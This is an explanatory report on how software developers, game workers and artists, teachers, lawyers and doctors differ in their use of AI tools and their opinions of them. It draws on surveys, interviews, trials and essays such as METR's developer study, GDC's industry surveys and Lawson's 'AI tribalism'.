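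Developers' trust in AI tools varies more by country than by experience, although most accounts of the dispute set young programmers against old ones. In 2025, 34% of developers in their first five years of work trusted AI's accuracy, compared with 31% of those with more than ten years' experience. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany.

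### Do the tools save time?

Surveys of time saved depend on developers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured the time directly in a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

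The trial's speed result is now mostly of historical interest. The developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models available in early 2025. A follow-up that METR described in February 2026 suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers returning from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, although the margins of error for both groups included no change. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers now held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the follow-up couldn't measure AI's benefit on those tasks.

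The developers misjudged how fast they were working, which still casts doubt on reports of both large time savings and large losses. Waiting for an AI to write code is less tiring than writing it, and the developers may have mistaken less effort for less time.

It also makes the latest figures from Atlassian, which sells project management software, hard to interpret. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI.

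The tools probably didn't get so much worse while developers were rushing to adopt agents. Some respondents may have overestimated how much time AI saved them in 2025 and since corrected their estimates. Others may have become so used to working with AI that they no longer count a quick task as time saved. A developer who finishes in two hours what once took five, and whose manager now expects it in two, might reasonably feel that she has saved no time.

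AI tools may also create work for people other than the developer using them. Atlassian found that engineering leaders spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. If AI saves a developer time but doubles the code a colleague has to review, the colleague has more work to do.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, users of AI agents were also more likely to report gains in productivity than in code quality. 69% agreed that agents had made them more productive, while 38% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code and 30% disagreed. Only 17% thought agents had improved collaboration in their team.

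### Which tasks do developers give to AI?

Developers who disagree about AI in general often agree about particular tasks. In 2026 Stack Overflow found that 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to release, run or repair software that customers were already using. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that about 75% of respondents found AI useful for writing code and 35% for communication.

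Ardan Labs, which trains programmers, points out that developers can compile code, run tests and compare the results with what they wanted. They can't run a similar test to find out whether an email will annoy a client. Easy checking also explains why developers use AI most for familiar code, where they need it least. Someone who knows a program well can quickly tell whether a suggestion fits.

Developers may also prefer different tools because they work in different ways. The web developer Nolan Lawson, whose essay on AI is discussed below, has a colleague who loves AI autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. The colleague never saw the point of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Lawson's experience was the opposite. One of his readers suggests that the divide is between programmers who start from an overall design and those who build up from small pieces,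 though he says he has no idea whether this is true. It seems plausible, because delegating to an agent means describing the whole task in advance, and some programmers only discover what they want by writing the code.

### Majors on two reasonable fears

Charity Majors, an engineer and co-founder of the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, argues that AI enthusiasts and sceptics are both afraid of something real. Willison (2026) quotes her June 2026 essay in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*. The enthusiasts have seen teams make sudden leaps by committing to AI, and fear that a company that waits for things to settle could go out of business first. The sceptics have seen teams release code faster than engineers can read it, and she says that the software then becomes less reliable, knowledge is lost, and the people on call burn out.

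She compares this to withdrawing money from "a trust account that took years to build". A team can do it for a while without visible problems. Suppose an agent rewrites how an online shop calculates tax, all the tests pass, and an engineer skims the change and approves it. Six months later the tax rules change, and nobody on the team knows how the calculation works or why the agent wrote it that way. The team could ask an agent to explain it, but would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

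Majors thinks the main difficulty is organisational, because "there is no natural feedback loop connecting enthusiasts with skeptics". A developer who releases a feature in a day is praised that week, but a colleague may be called at three in the morning months later when it fails. Unless someone traces the failure back to the original decision, the enthusiast keeps seeing only the gains and the sceptic only the damage. Their disagreement could persist even if both were open to evidence.

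Majors's account explains a good deal about disputes within a team, and it is more useful than calling one side stubborn. But it assumes that everyone on the team wants both speed and reliability, and that they differ only in which danger they have noticed. It doesn't cover people who would object to AI even if it wrote flawless code. Her company also sells tools that help engineers understand running software, and demand for those would presumably grow if fewer people understood the code.

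### Lawson's reluctant conversion

In January 2026, Lawson wrote in *AI tribalism* that a year earlier he had thought language models were amusing toys, unsuitable for serious software. By the time of writing, Claude Code was producing about 90% of his code, and he mostly touched up the results.

Lawson attributes his earlier doubts about AI partly to other people's attitudes to it. The first people he saw praising it had previously promoted cryptocurrency, and he understood his managers to be telling programmers to learn the tools that would replace them. The best engineers he knew had tried AI and were unimpressed. It was natural to conclude that AI was for people who didn't understand programming, and he thinks many developers still believe this even though the facts have changed.

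He uses AI to fix bad AI code. An automated reviewer finds bugs in what Claude wrote, and he passes them back to Claude, which fixes them. He has also had agents look for security flaws and test performance. They were poor at making websites accessible to disabled people until he asked for it explicitly and gave them a browser to check their work. He argues that companies will accept the result if it is good enough and costs less than a developer's salary, though he doesn't claim that it is excellent.

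Lawson has come to believe that AI coding tools are effective, but he is hardly an enthusiast. He says he didn't want this future, and he told a reader that he was still "terrified" about what AI was doing to his profession.

Tribalism explains some of his own experience, since he admits that smug supporters put him off a tool he later found useful. It explains less well why everyone else disagrees with him. One reader, who had been both enthusiastic and terrified for years, replied that his own views came from using the tools, and that most sceptics' views probably did too. METR's first trial suggests that experienced developers working on code they knew well had good reasons other than tribalism to be unimpressed in early 2025.

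### The case for refusing

A firm sceptic can still believe that AI is useful. Tim McCormack, who commented on Lawson's essay, calls himself an "AI hater" but accepts that some people get value from the tools. He thinks the tools also do a lot of damage to others, and often to the people using them. He refuses on principle to use them until he has no other choice.

McCormack also disputes the warning that developers who wait will fall behind. He argues that the tools change so quickly that anything he learned today would soon be out of date, and that if they keep getting easier to use, he should be able to learn what he needs within a week. Lawson agreed. He had barely used language models before he took up Claude Code, and he learned it without much trouble. This challenges the enthusiasts in Majors's account, who fear that companies that hold back will never catch up. Programmers at those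 companies may still be able to learn the tools later, although the companies could lose customers in the meantime.

Another reader, Bruno A, objected that nobody in these discussions mentions that the tools were built on "theft of other people's work". Lawson replied that the models had learned from his code too, and that he didn't mind because most of it was licensed for anyone to reuse. Bruno A answered that Lawson could consent only for himself, which seems right. Whether training a model on someone's code without permission is theft is a legal and moral question that the quality of the model's output doesn't settle. Many artists make the same complaint.

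A reader called edsu rejected the word "tribalism", arguing that professional developers have a duty to think about the social and political effects of technical decisions. On this view, a programmer who refuses to use AI because of its effects on workers or the climate is doing part of her job, much as an architect might refuse a cheap but dangerous material. Environmental concern is fairly common among developers who do use AI. In the State of Web Dev AI survey, 58% of women and non-binary respondents and 37% of men were concerned about the resources AI consumes. Lawson grants in his essay that AI may be harming the planet, but argues that companies will adopt it anyway. He is probably right about the companies, but an objector can agree and still refuse to take part.

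Besides complaining about bugs, sceptics also argue that AI coding tools keep programmers from learning what they need to know about their software. Someone has to know what a program is for, which customers depend on its odd behaviour, and which past mistakes its awkward parts exist to prevent. Programmers acquire much of this knowledge by writing and repairing the code. If agents do that work, they say, programmers won't gain that knowledge, and automated review can't supply what nobody wrote down. A second AI may also miss the same errors as the first, especially if both have misinterpreted the program's purpose in the same way.

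Enthusiasts can reply that programmers have always had to maintain code written by people who have since left, and that an agent can read an entire program faster than any new employee. They can also point to the bugs that Lawson's automated reviewer found, which he says he would never have thought of. These are good replies about individual errors, but the sceptics' argument about lost knowledge concerns what happens to a team over several years. Developers have not used agents widely for long enough to test that argument.

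Cost could also divide developers. Askayo thinks that investors have been subsidising AI tools and that developers who now depend on them are starting to pay more. Lawson writes that the tools would be worth having at twice the price. Sceptics who expect prices to rise much more than that could reasonably see today's savings as temporary.

### What happens to the craft, and to jobs?

Some developers agree that AI works but disagree about whether it has made programming better. James, a reader of Lawson's, remembers learning to program alone with a book, then asking questions online and getting either an answer or an insult. Now he has an "AI buddy" that doesn't judge him, and he is building small projects he never expected to have time for. He adds that he doesn't trust it blindly.

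Askayo writes that developers now have fewer long, unbroken sessions of just writing code, which he misses and James may be glad to lose. He also writes that competence is what makes the work enjoyable. Lawson has one agent writing code and another checking it, and he wonders what his job is. Programmers who enjoy seeing a finished product will probably welcome these changes more than those who enjoy solving the puzzles along the way. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 20% said that using AI had made them less confident in their own problem-solving.

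Fear for jobs was fairly uncommon in the same surveys, where 68% of respondents in 2024 and 64% in 2025 said AI was not a threat to their current job. But nearly half of the web developers in the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey feared that AI would displace them, and one web developer predicted that the trend "will be devastating to our sector". The surveys cover different people, so comparing them can't show how much fear grew between 2025 and 2026. The question about a "current job" is also narrower, since a developer may feel safe in her job but doubt that she could find another.

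Stack Overflow found that 22% of developers were happy at work in 2026, down from 24% a year earlier, while 33% were unhappy and 45% complacent. The company links the decline to the speed of innovation and uncertainty in the market, but didn't separate the effects of AI and lay-offs.

The share of respondents who work entirely for themselves rose from 4% to about 10% in one year. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents are enabling some of them to run a company alone. It also notes that job offers have become scarce, and that people who can't get hired may work for themselves instead.

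## Why are game makers and artists so hostile to generative AI?

In 2026, more than half of the video game workers surveyed by the Game Developers Conference (GDC) thought generative AI was bad for their industry, and fewer than one in ten thought it was good. GDC, a trade event in San Francisco, surveys the industry every year. The share calling AI's impact negative rose from 18% in its *2024 State of the Game Industry* (2024) to 30% in *2025 State of the Game Industry* (2025) and 52% in *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), published in January. GDC then moved publication to the end of the year, so 2026 had a second survey. IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026) reports that 40% of game workers in that survey used AI and 55% were critical of it.

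| | 2024 | 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative impact on the industry | 18% | 30% | 52% | 55% |
| Mixed impact | 57% | 51% | 30% | 35% |
| Positive impact | 21% | 13% | 7% | 8% |
| Use generative AI themselves | 31% | 36% | 36% | 40% |

Each survey had between 2,300 and just over 3,000 respondents. All the samples were opt-in, although GDC gives margins of error. More than half of the respondents in 2025 and January 2026 lived in the United States.

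### How much of the rise is real?

GDC warned in January 2026 that changes to its survey made comparisons with earlier years difficult, though it still put three years of results on one chart. GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views* reports that GDC had hired an outside consultant, moved to a new survey platform and begun tailoring the questions to each person's job. GDC also tried to reach more people outside the United States and more who don't make games, such as marketers and investors.

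Adding business people to the survey should have made the results less negative, since 19% of executives called AI's impact positive, compared with 7% of all respondents. If that was the main change in the sample, the true rise in negative views was larger than the published one. But the mix of jobs may have changed very little. In 2025, people could choose several jobs and chose two on average. Design, writing, programming and art made up 53% of those choices. In January 2026, people gave one main job, and 55% chose one of these fields.

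A fall in the share of solo developers could have exaggerated the rise in negative views. In 2025, 21% of respondents worked alone, while in January 2026 only 8% described themselves as solo developers. Someone who can't afford an artist or a programmer has more reason than most to welcome AI. If no solo developer in the 2026 sample thought AI harmful, about 57% of the other respondents must have. Restoring solo developers to 21% of the sample would then lower the total from 52% to 45%. Even on this extreme assumption, 15 points of the 22-point rise would remain.

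A change in the mix of jobs can't explain the whole rise either. In January 2026 the most negative large groups were artists (64%), designers and writers (63%) and programmers (59%). For the total to be 52%, about 40% of everyone else must also have been negative, which is about ten points higher than the figure for the whole sample a year earlier.

The comparison between 2024 and 2025 has a different problem, because GDC changed its question from what impact AI "will have" to what impact it "is having". A designer who expected AI to destroy jobs within five years would have answered "negative" to the old question but might have answered "mixed" to the new one, so the change could hide part of the rise in negative answers. It could also exaggerate the fall in positive answers, because some people may have had hopes for AI that it hadn't yet fulfilled.

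Most of the rise is therefore probably real, unless people who were angry about AI also became much more likely to fill in the survey. The rise seems to have stopped during 2026. In January, 11% of respondents didn't choose negative, mixed or positive, compared with about 2% in November. Among those who chose one of the three, 58% chose negative in January and 56% in November. The November sample was also more international. Takahashi (2026), in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*, reports that it was 12% larger and covered 69 countries, because GDC thought people in Asia had different views from those in North America and Europe.

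### Who uses it, and do they like it?

In January 2026, 30% of respondents at game studios used AI for work, compared with 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms, according to GDC. Upper managers (47%) used it more than the staff below them (29%). The heaviest users also tended to be the least hostile, perhaps because managers who use AI to draft emails don't usually worry that it will take over their jobs. AI use also varies by business model. In November, 70% of respondents at studios that make only mobile games used it.

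Still, few users think AI is good for the industry. In January, 7% of respondents called its impact positive, while 36% used it. Even if everyone in that 7% was a user, at least four in five users gave some other answer. The totals don't show how many users thought it harmful.

Some game workers use AI because they feel they have to. An artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." 林 (2026) reports in *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* that 27% of developers at the studios with the biggest budgets felt encouraged or pressed to use AI, compared with 9% at independent studios.

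Most respondents who use AI also keep its output away from players. In January 2026, 81% of these users used it for research or brainstorming and 47% for help with code. Only 19% used it to make game assets, such as pictures and 3D models (about 7% of all respondents), and 5% used it for player-facing features.

### Consent

GDC received more than 1,600 comments in January 2026 about what guided people's decisions to use AI. About 30% opposed any use, based on sorting by an AI tool. The main complaints were about the source of the training data, AI's energy use, and the risk to jobs.

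Developers train image generators on very large collections of existing pictures. One respondent to the 2024 GDC survey objected that the companies had built these collections from the work of professionals who hadn't consented, and had made that work difficult or impossible to remove. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative professionals and summed up their demands as consent, credit and compensation. Some of those interviewed didn't want credit because they worried it would associate their names with poor AI images.

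Artists who accuse generative AI of theft often object both to the use of their work without permission and to the competition that follows. A Chinese painter in Meng and colleagues' study said it was unfair for AI to borrow from her drawings without asking, and that this was also "stealing my future opportunities". A company could answer the complaint about permission by licensing every picture it used, but an illustrator who refused to sell a licence could still lose clients to a model trained on the work of artists who agreed.

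Licensing might therefore win over some objectors but not others. The owner of a Norwegian game studio told GDC that the team might be interested in AI if it were ethically sourced, practical and likely to last. A British game designer said they would "rather quit the industry than use generative AI".

### Replacement and layoffs

Artists can lose work to AI even if they think its output is worse than theirs, because their employers or clients may not care. In Anthropic's interviews, a creative director said they no longer needed a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day, and accepted that "my gain is another creative's loss". A voice actor said some parts of the trade, such as industrial voice work, had "essentially died".

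Those who keep their jobs may not benefit much either. A Chinese painter used to make one game concept drawing a week, which made her among the fastest in her company. With AI she could make three a day, but her salary had barely changed.

Game workers have also faced several years of layoffs. In January 2026, 28% of GDC's respondents had lost a job in the previous two years, and GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years* gives the figure for November. Companies seldom cite AI as the reason. When GDC asked people affected by layoffs what reasons their companies had given, 43% named restructuring, 38% budget cuts and 6% automation or AI.

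Employers may prefer not to admit that they are replacing people with AI, and "restructuring" could include such replacements. AI might also lead to job losses without doing anyone's work. A programmer in India blamed investors who wanted their money back quickly so they could put it into generative AI.

Losing a job doesn't seem to turn people against AI. In 2025, GDC found that developers who had been through a layoff in the past year were no more likely than others to have concerns about AI. However, about five in six respondents already had ethical concerns, so there was little room for a difference. People who hope to enter the industry may be more affected. Of about 50 students GDC surveyed in January 2026, 57% thought AI was having a negative impact, and some cited AI as one reason they expected to struggle to find work. Most teachers in a similar survey called its impact mixed.

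### Quality and authorship

Many game makers think AI does poor work. GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games* draws on interviews with 25 independent developers who avoid AI. Respondents to GDC's November survey also complained of low-quality AI games filling Steam, the main online shop for PC games. A flood of new games could hurt developers even if many of the games were decent, because players would find it harder to notice any one game.

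Among the Chinese painters, complaints about quality faded for a while as the tools improved. Meng and colleagues counted words such as "ugly" and "trash" 155 times in their 2022 interviews, 34 times in 2023 and almost never in 2024. But by 2025, six painters had grown tired of AI images because they found them too polished or too much alike.

Objections about authorship don't depend on quality. The Norwegian studio owner didn't want tools that make assets "because creating the game is what gives us joy". A painter asked what her signature would mean if people couldn't tell her work from a machine's. Someone who feels this way could refuse to use a model even if she accepted that it was excellent, that its makers had paid for their data and that her job was safe.

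People who do use AI also worry about authorship. All 125 creative workers in Anthropic's interviews said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Some of the Chinese painters dealt with this by keeping part of the work for themselves. One always drew the character's face, and another sketched by hand, let AI add the colour, then corrected the result.

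Software developers in general complain more about errors, which they can often find by running the code. But no test can settle whether a picture is the artist's own or whether the training data behind it was fair. Game programmers were still almost as negative as game artists, while only 22% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey had an unfavourable view of using AI tools. The survey questions differ, but working alongside artists in an industry with so many layoffs may shape game programmers' opinions as much as the tools do.

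### The case for using it

The most practical argument for AI is that some small teams couldn't make their games without it. A solo developer in Germany told GDC that if a one-person team couldn't otherwise manage something, "It is worse to NOT make the game." *Slotbound*, which a solo developer made using generative AI tools, took more than $1 million in its first week on Steam (Wen, 2026). That shows many players will buy a game made with AI, though one hit is little evidence of how such games usually sell.

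This argument doesn't address the complaint about consent, since a developer who couldn't have afforded an artist may still be using a model trained on artists' work. It is a better response to the complaint about jobs, because no artist loses a commission that the developer could never have paid for. One self-funded developer in Washington State couldn't compete without using some AI, but refused to put any of its output in the game.

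Others defend AI as ordinary help with dull or difficult tasks. A neurodivergent marketing consultant used it to break large projects into small steps. A security worker compared the hostility to a "moral panic" over early computer graphics in films. But computer graphics still needed artists to make the pictures, and critics dispute that AI is a similar tool.

Some defenders of generative AI expect the same outcome that its critics fear. One machine learning specialist who called AI's impact positive was working on a platform intended to "put all game devs out of work" and let children direct their own games. In Morris's terms, this person and many of the critics agree that AI will be effective but disagree completely about its valence, or whether its effects will be good or bad.

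### Creative workers who use AI quietly

Anthropic interviewed 125 creative workers, about half of them writers and a fifth visual artists. Of these workers, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved their work. A web writer went from 2,000 polished words a day to more than 5,000, and a photographer cut clients' waiting time from 12 weeks to about three.

In the same interviews, 70% of interviewees mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged their AI use, so at least 67% both saved time and had this worry. A map artist didn't want the business tied to "AI and the stigma that surrounds it". A game designer in California told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash."

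The stigma around using AI may be less peculiar to the arts than the hostility in online art communities suggests. In Anthropic's general sample, 69% of workers mentioned it, almost the same as the share of creatives who described managing it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because someone can mention a stigma without having to manage it.

Game developers and visual artists in Anthropic's interviews were both highly satisfied and very worried. One artist feared having to sell AI-generated work just to make a living. In a survey of 403 American writers by Varanasi and colleagues, the largest group similarly saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator. Anthropic's interviews can't show how common such mixed feelings are among creative workers as a whole, because they were about how people used AI in their work. With 97% saying it saved them time, few of those interviewed can have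 refused to use it outright.

### Chinese painters who changed their minds

Some artists have become much more favourable to AI. In 2021, Meng and colleagues recruited 17 Chinese digital painters through social media, 11 professionals and six hobbyists. They surveyed and interviewed them every year until 2025, when 13 remained. The table shows the painters' average agreement with two statements on a scale from 0 to 10.

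| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about applying generative AI to creative work | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Painters taking part | 17 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

The four painters who left can't account for the change, because the 2025 average would still have been 5.8 if they had all stayed and scored 0. But 17 volunteers who agreed to be studied for five years are too few and too unusual to represent Chinese artists.

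Their approval grew, but their concern about copyright didn't fall. Agreeing with the second statement doesn't necessarily mean objecting to training, though, since a painter who uses AI might want clearer rights over her own pictures. The painters' average concern that AI would make all art look alike fell from 7.4 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024.

By 2025 the professionals were more positive than the hobbyists (about 8 compared with 6), although Meng and colleagues based this comparison on only eight people. The professionals had more reason to use AI because of their employers and clients. One professional said, "I have no choice—my colleagues are already using it". People who have to use a tool may learn to see its advantages, or may persuade themselves that they like it.

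The painters may also have been less happy than their scores suggest. In 2025 the professionals rated their concern that AI would reduce demand or harm artists' careers at only about 2.5. Yet in interviews that year, five of the 13 painters reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment.

These painters warmed to AI while GDC's respondents turned against it, possibly because the painters rated AI's use in creative work, while GDC asked about its effect on an industry. The painter who made three drawings a day for almost the same salary might have given AI a high score in one survey and a low one in the other. The two groups also live mostly in different countries, and Ipsos has found that people in Asia are much more excited about AI than North Americans are.

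The painters' peers also tended to push them towards AI, whereas the Californian designer's peers made it safer to keep quiet. In 2022 one painter felt out of touch if he ignored the AI drafts in his colleagues' group chat, and by 2024 some clients asked why an artist hadn't used AI. By 2025 the pressure was less one-sided. One painter felt "caught in between" when friends who thought real artists must reject AI completely argued with friends who posted AI drafts every day.

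## What divides teachers, doctors and lawyers over AI?

Most American schoolteachers who use AI at work say it makes them more productive, but fewer than one teacher in ten thinks it has been good for schools. One possible reason is that teachers have to judge work that students may have done with AI, whereas doctors and lawyers are mainly responsible for AI's errors in their own work. If responsibility shapes opinion, teachers should worry most about what AI does to their students, and doctors and lawyers about mistakes that harm a patient or lose a case. This predicts fairly well what each profession worries about, but is much worse at predicting how much each profession likes AI.

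### Teachers' own use and their students' use

Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled a probability sample of 545 American teachers, from preschool through high school, between April 27 and May 5, with a margin of error of five percentage points. It found that 62% had used AI in their work, mostly to make quizzes and study guides or to plan lessons.

| Teachers' view | Share |
|---|---|
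| AI has made me more productive (users only) | 69% |
| AI has improved my teaching materials (users only) | 72% |
| "AI is mostly just a shortcut" for students fits my view very or extremely well | 55% |
| AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking (same scale) | 54% |
| AI helps students who are behind to catch up (same scale) | 3% |
| AI's overall impact on school education is positive | 9% |
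| AI's overall impact on school education is negative | 40% |

The 69% covers only teachers who use AI, so about 43% of all teachers say it has made them more productive. Only 9% call its impact on education positive, so at least about a third of teachers benefit from AI without thinking it good for schools. They aren't necessarily hostile to it, since 49% of teachers call its impact mixed.

These views are consistent. A teacher's AI-written quiz works as long as the questions are good, but a student who has AI write an essay misses the practice the essay was for.

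Teachers also seldom let AI judge students' work. Only 15% of those who use AI have used it for grading or written feedback. In *Faculty Experience with Generative AI Integration into the Teaching and Learning Process*, Anders and Akopyan (2026) describe interviews from spring 2024 with five university teachers in Armenia. One thought giving students AI feedback would be a "disservice". Two colleagues who strongly opposed AI declined to be interviewed, so the study probably makes the department seem more open to AI than it was.

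Teachers' unease about AI has little to do with fear for their own jobs. In the Ipsos survey, 20% agreed that AI would eventually reduce the need for teachers, and 68% disagreed. But 57% said AI made it harder to assess what students know, and 39% now require students to do more work by hand.

Schools give teachers little guidance on using AI. In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Ash and Senseman report a survey of 2,069 public school teachers from a probability-based panel in February and March 2026. Only 18% had received any formal guidance on using AI in their own work, and 58% had received no guidance at all on using it for grading and feedback.

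Teachers (24%) and academics (19%) were also 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to have seen thinking skills decline at first hand, according to Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 active Claude users. Presumably most were describing their students, and 16% of students also reported signs of such decline, which supports the teachers' accounts.

Among tradespeople, 45% had learned something with AI's help and only 4% had seen thinking skills decline. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn. This is plausible, but part of the gap may come from how many people each respondent observes. A teacher with 120 students has many more chances to notice a decline than an electrician teaching himself.

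### What educators discuss on Reddit

Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, collected 270,929 posts and comments that mentioned AI in 26 education forums on Reddit between November 2022 and April 2026. They discarded about 6.5% as irrelevant and sorted the rest into 17 themes, using a statistical method that groups texts by shared words. The table shows the three most common themes in eight of the forums.

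| Forum | Main subject | Most common themes |
|---|---|---|
| r/Teachers | School teaching | Reactions to AI in class (14%), misconduct (13%), effects on learning (12%) |
| r/TeachingUK | School teaching in Britain | Using AI for one's own tasks (20%), debate about AI (12%), career worries (10%) |
| r/Professors | University teaching | Misconduct (22%), debate about AI (12%), redesigning assessments (10%) |
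| r/College | Undergraduate study | Detection (22%), misconduct (15%), career worries (11%) |
| r/GradSchool | Graduate study | Detection (18%), misconduct (10%), debate about AI (10%) |
| r/PhD | Doctoral study | Debate about AI (14%), using AI for one's own tasks (13%), choice of degree (13%) |
| r/LawSchool | Legal training | Career worries (18%), debate about AI (18%), using AI for one's own tasks (12%) |
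| r/medicalschool | Medical training | Career worries (31%), debate about AI (16%), reactions to AI (10%) |

University teachers and undergraduates seem to describe the same dispute over cheating from opposite sides. Professors write about how to prove that a student cheated and what to do about it, while students often write about detection software wrongly flagging their work. Schoolteachers write more about whether their students can still read and write well. Yüce and colleagues explain that university teachers encounter AI mainly in submitted assignments, while schoolteachers watch its effects on learning more closely. In r/PhD, where many members do their own research, using AI for one's own work is among the most common topics.

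This mostly fits the idea that people's concerns depend on their responsibilities. The exception is r/TeachingUK, where teachers do much the same job as those in r/Teachers but talk most about using AI themselves. The forum accounts for only about 2,200 of the posts and comments, compared with 36,000 for r/Teachers, but it suggests that policing students isn't the only thing teachers care about.

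The boundary between "detection" and "misconduct" is blurred. Two people who checked 583 posts chose the same theme only 43% of the time, and many of their disagreements were over the different sides of a cheating dispute. The distinction between these disputes and using AI for one's own work is more reliable. But posts about misconduct drew an average of 36 comments, compared with 11 for posts about using AI for one's own tasks. Because comments count towards each theme's share, cheating probably takes up more of the discussion than it does of teachers' working lives.

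The discussion has also become more practical. From July 2024 onwards, the share of discussion about detection was 4.4 percentage points lower than in the ten months after ChatGPT's release, and the share about using AI for one's own tasks was 2.1 points higher.

### Lawyers find errors and keep using AI

Lawyers have much clearer rules than teachers. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to understand an AI tool's abilities and limits, and to check its output as thoroughly as the task and the tool require. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which describes this advice, also cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents involving AI "hallucinations", such as citations of court cases that don't exist. Lawyers in the early cases often told judges they hadn't known that AI could invent things. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that professional guidance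 since 2024 has greatly weakened this defence.

*From Process to Evidence* objects that such rules leave the evaluation of AI to those least able to do it. That is a fair objection when it comes to judging a tool as a whole, but any lawyer can check whether a case exists.

Nearly half of the lawyers in Anthropic's interviews had encountered unreliable AI output themselves, compared with 29% of all respondents. Yet lawyers were also the most likely to say AI had actually helped them with decisions. One explanation is that lawyers check its answers more. Someone who looks up every citation will find more false ones than someone who trusts the answer. They can then discard the false citations and still use a good argument. However, the interviews missed lawyers who had given up on AI, so the finding may not apply to the whole profession.

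Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports frequent use of AI but falling enthusiasm for it among American lawyers. The share of law firm lawyers who used AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. The trade-press survey covered 506 lawyers and ran from November 2025 to January 2026, but the article doesn't explain how Law360 chose them.

| Law firm lawyers | Positive about AI, 2025 | Positive, 2026 | Neutral, 2025 | Neutral, 2026 |
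|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI three or more times a week | 73% | 51% | 21% | 44% |
| Use AI up to twice a week | 38% | 16% | 41% | 58% |

The share of frequent users with a positive view fell from 73% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, but frequent users grew from 27% to 47% of law firm lawyers. As a result, frequent users with a positive view rose from about 20% of all law firm lawyers to about 24%. Much of the fall among frequent users could come from reluctant lawyers starting to use AI often, as may have happened among developers.

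Few frequent users have become hostile, with about 5% neither positive nor neutral in both years. Some of the "neutral" ones are probably ambivalent, since Law360 reports that many lawyers who use AI see both large advantages and large drawbacks. Law firm lawyers worried most about wrong answers, then about malpractice claims, as we would expect if responsibility for their work shapes their views of AI.

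But responsibility hasn't kept lawyers from using AI. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that use rose from 30% to 62% in two years, while more lawyers were getting into trouble for invented citations. The most common use was legal research. Among users, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular specialised legal tool. Among lawyers who chose not to use AI, 59% cited ethical concerns. That could mean a moral objection to AI or a fear of breaking professional rules, such as those on confidentiality.

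Judges are responsible both for ruling on lawyers' AI errors and for their own decisions. According to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), researchers contacted a random sample of 502 American federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used generative AI in their judicial work, but Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) puts weekly or daily use of AI tools at 22.4%. With so few replies, the margin of error is about eight points, even assuming the judges who didn't reply would have answered similarly.

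Federal judges have the same duties but disagree about whether the people who work for them should use AI. One in three permit or encourage it, while 20% formally prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

### Doctors are more enthusiastic, but want to know who is liable

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 American doctors in January and early February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). In its summary, the association says that over 80% use AI professionally, double the share in 2023. In the detailed results, 72% named at least one use, nearly double the comparable 38% in 2023, and another 9% weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.

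The share of doctors who were more excited than concerned about AI in their professional lives rose from 30% in 2023 to 35% in 2024 and 37% in 2026. Another 40% were equally excited and concerned, which leaves at most 23% who were mainly concerned. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of American adults were mainly concerned, though Pew asked about AI in daily life rather than at work.

Doctors' answers reflect their responsibility for patients in two ways. They ranked clear rules on liability first among seven regulatory actions that might make them trust and adopt AI. They also use AI most where a mistake is easier to catch or less likely to harm a patient. While 39% used it to summarise medical research and standards of care, only 17% did so to assist with diagnosis, even though 74% expected it to help with diagnostic ability. Some doctors may lack access to diagnostic AI tools, so caution needn't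 explain the whole gap.

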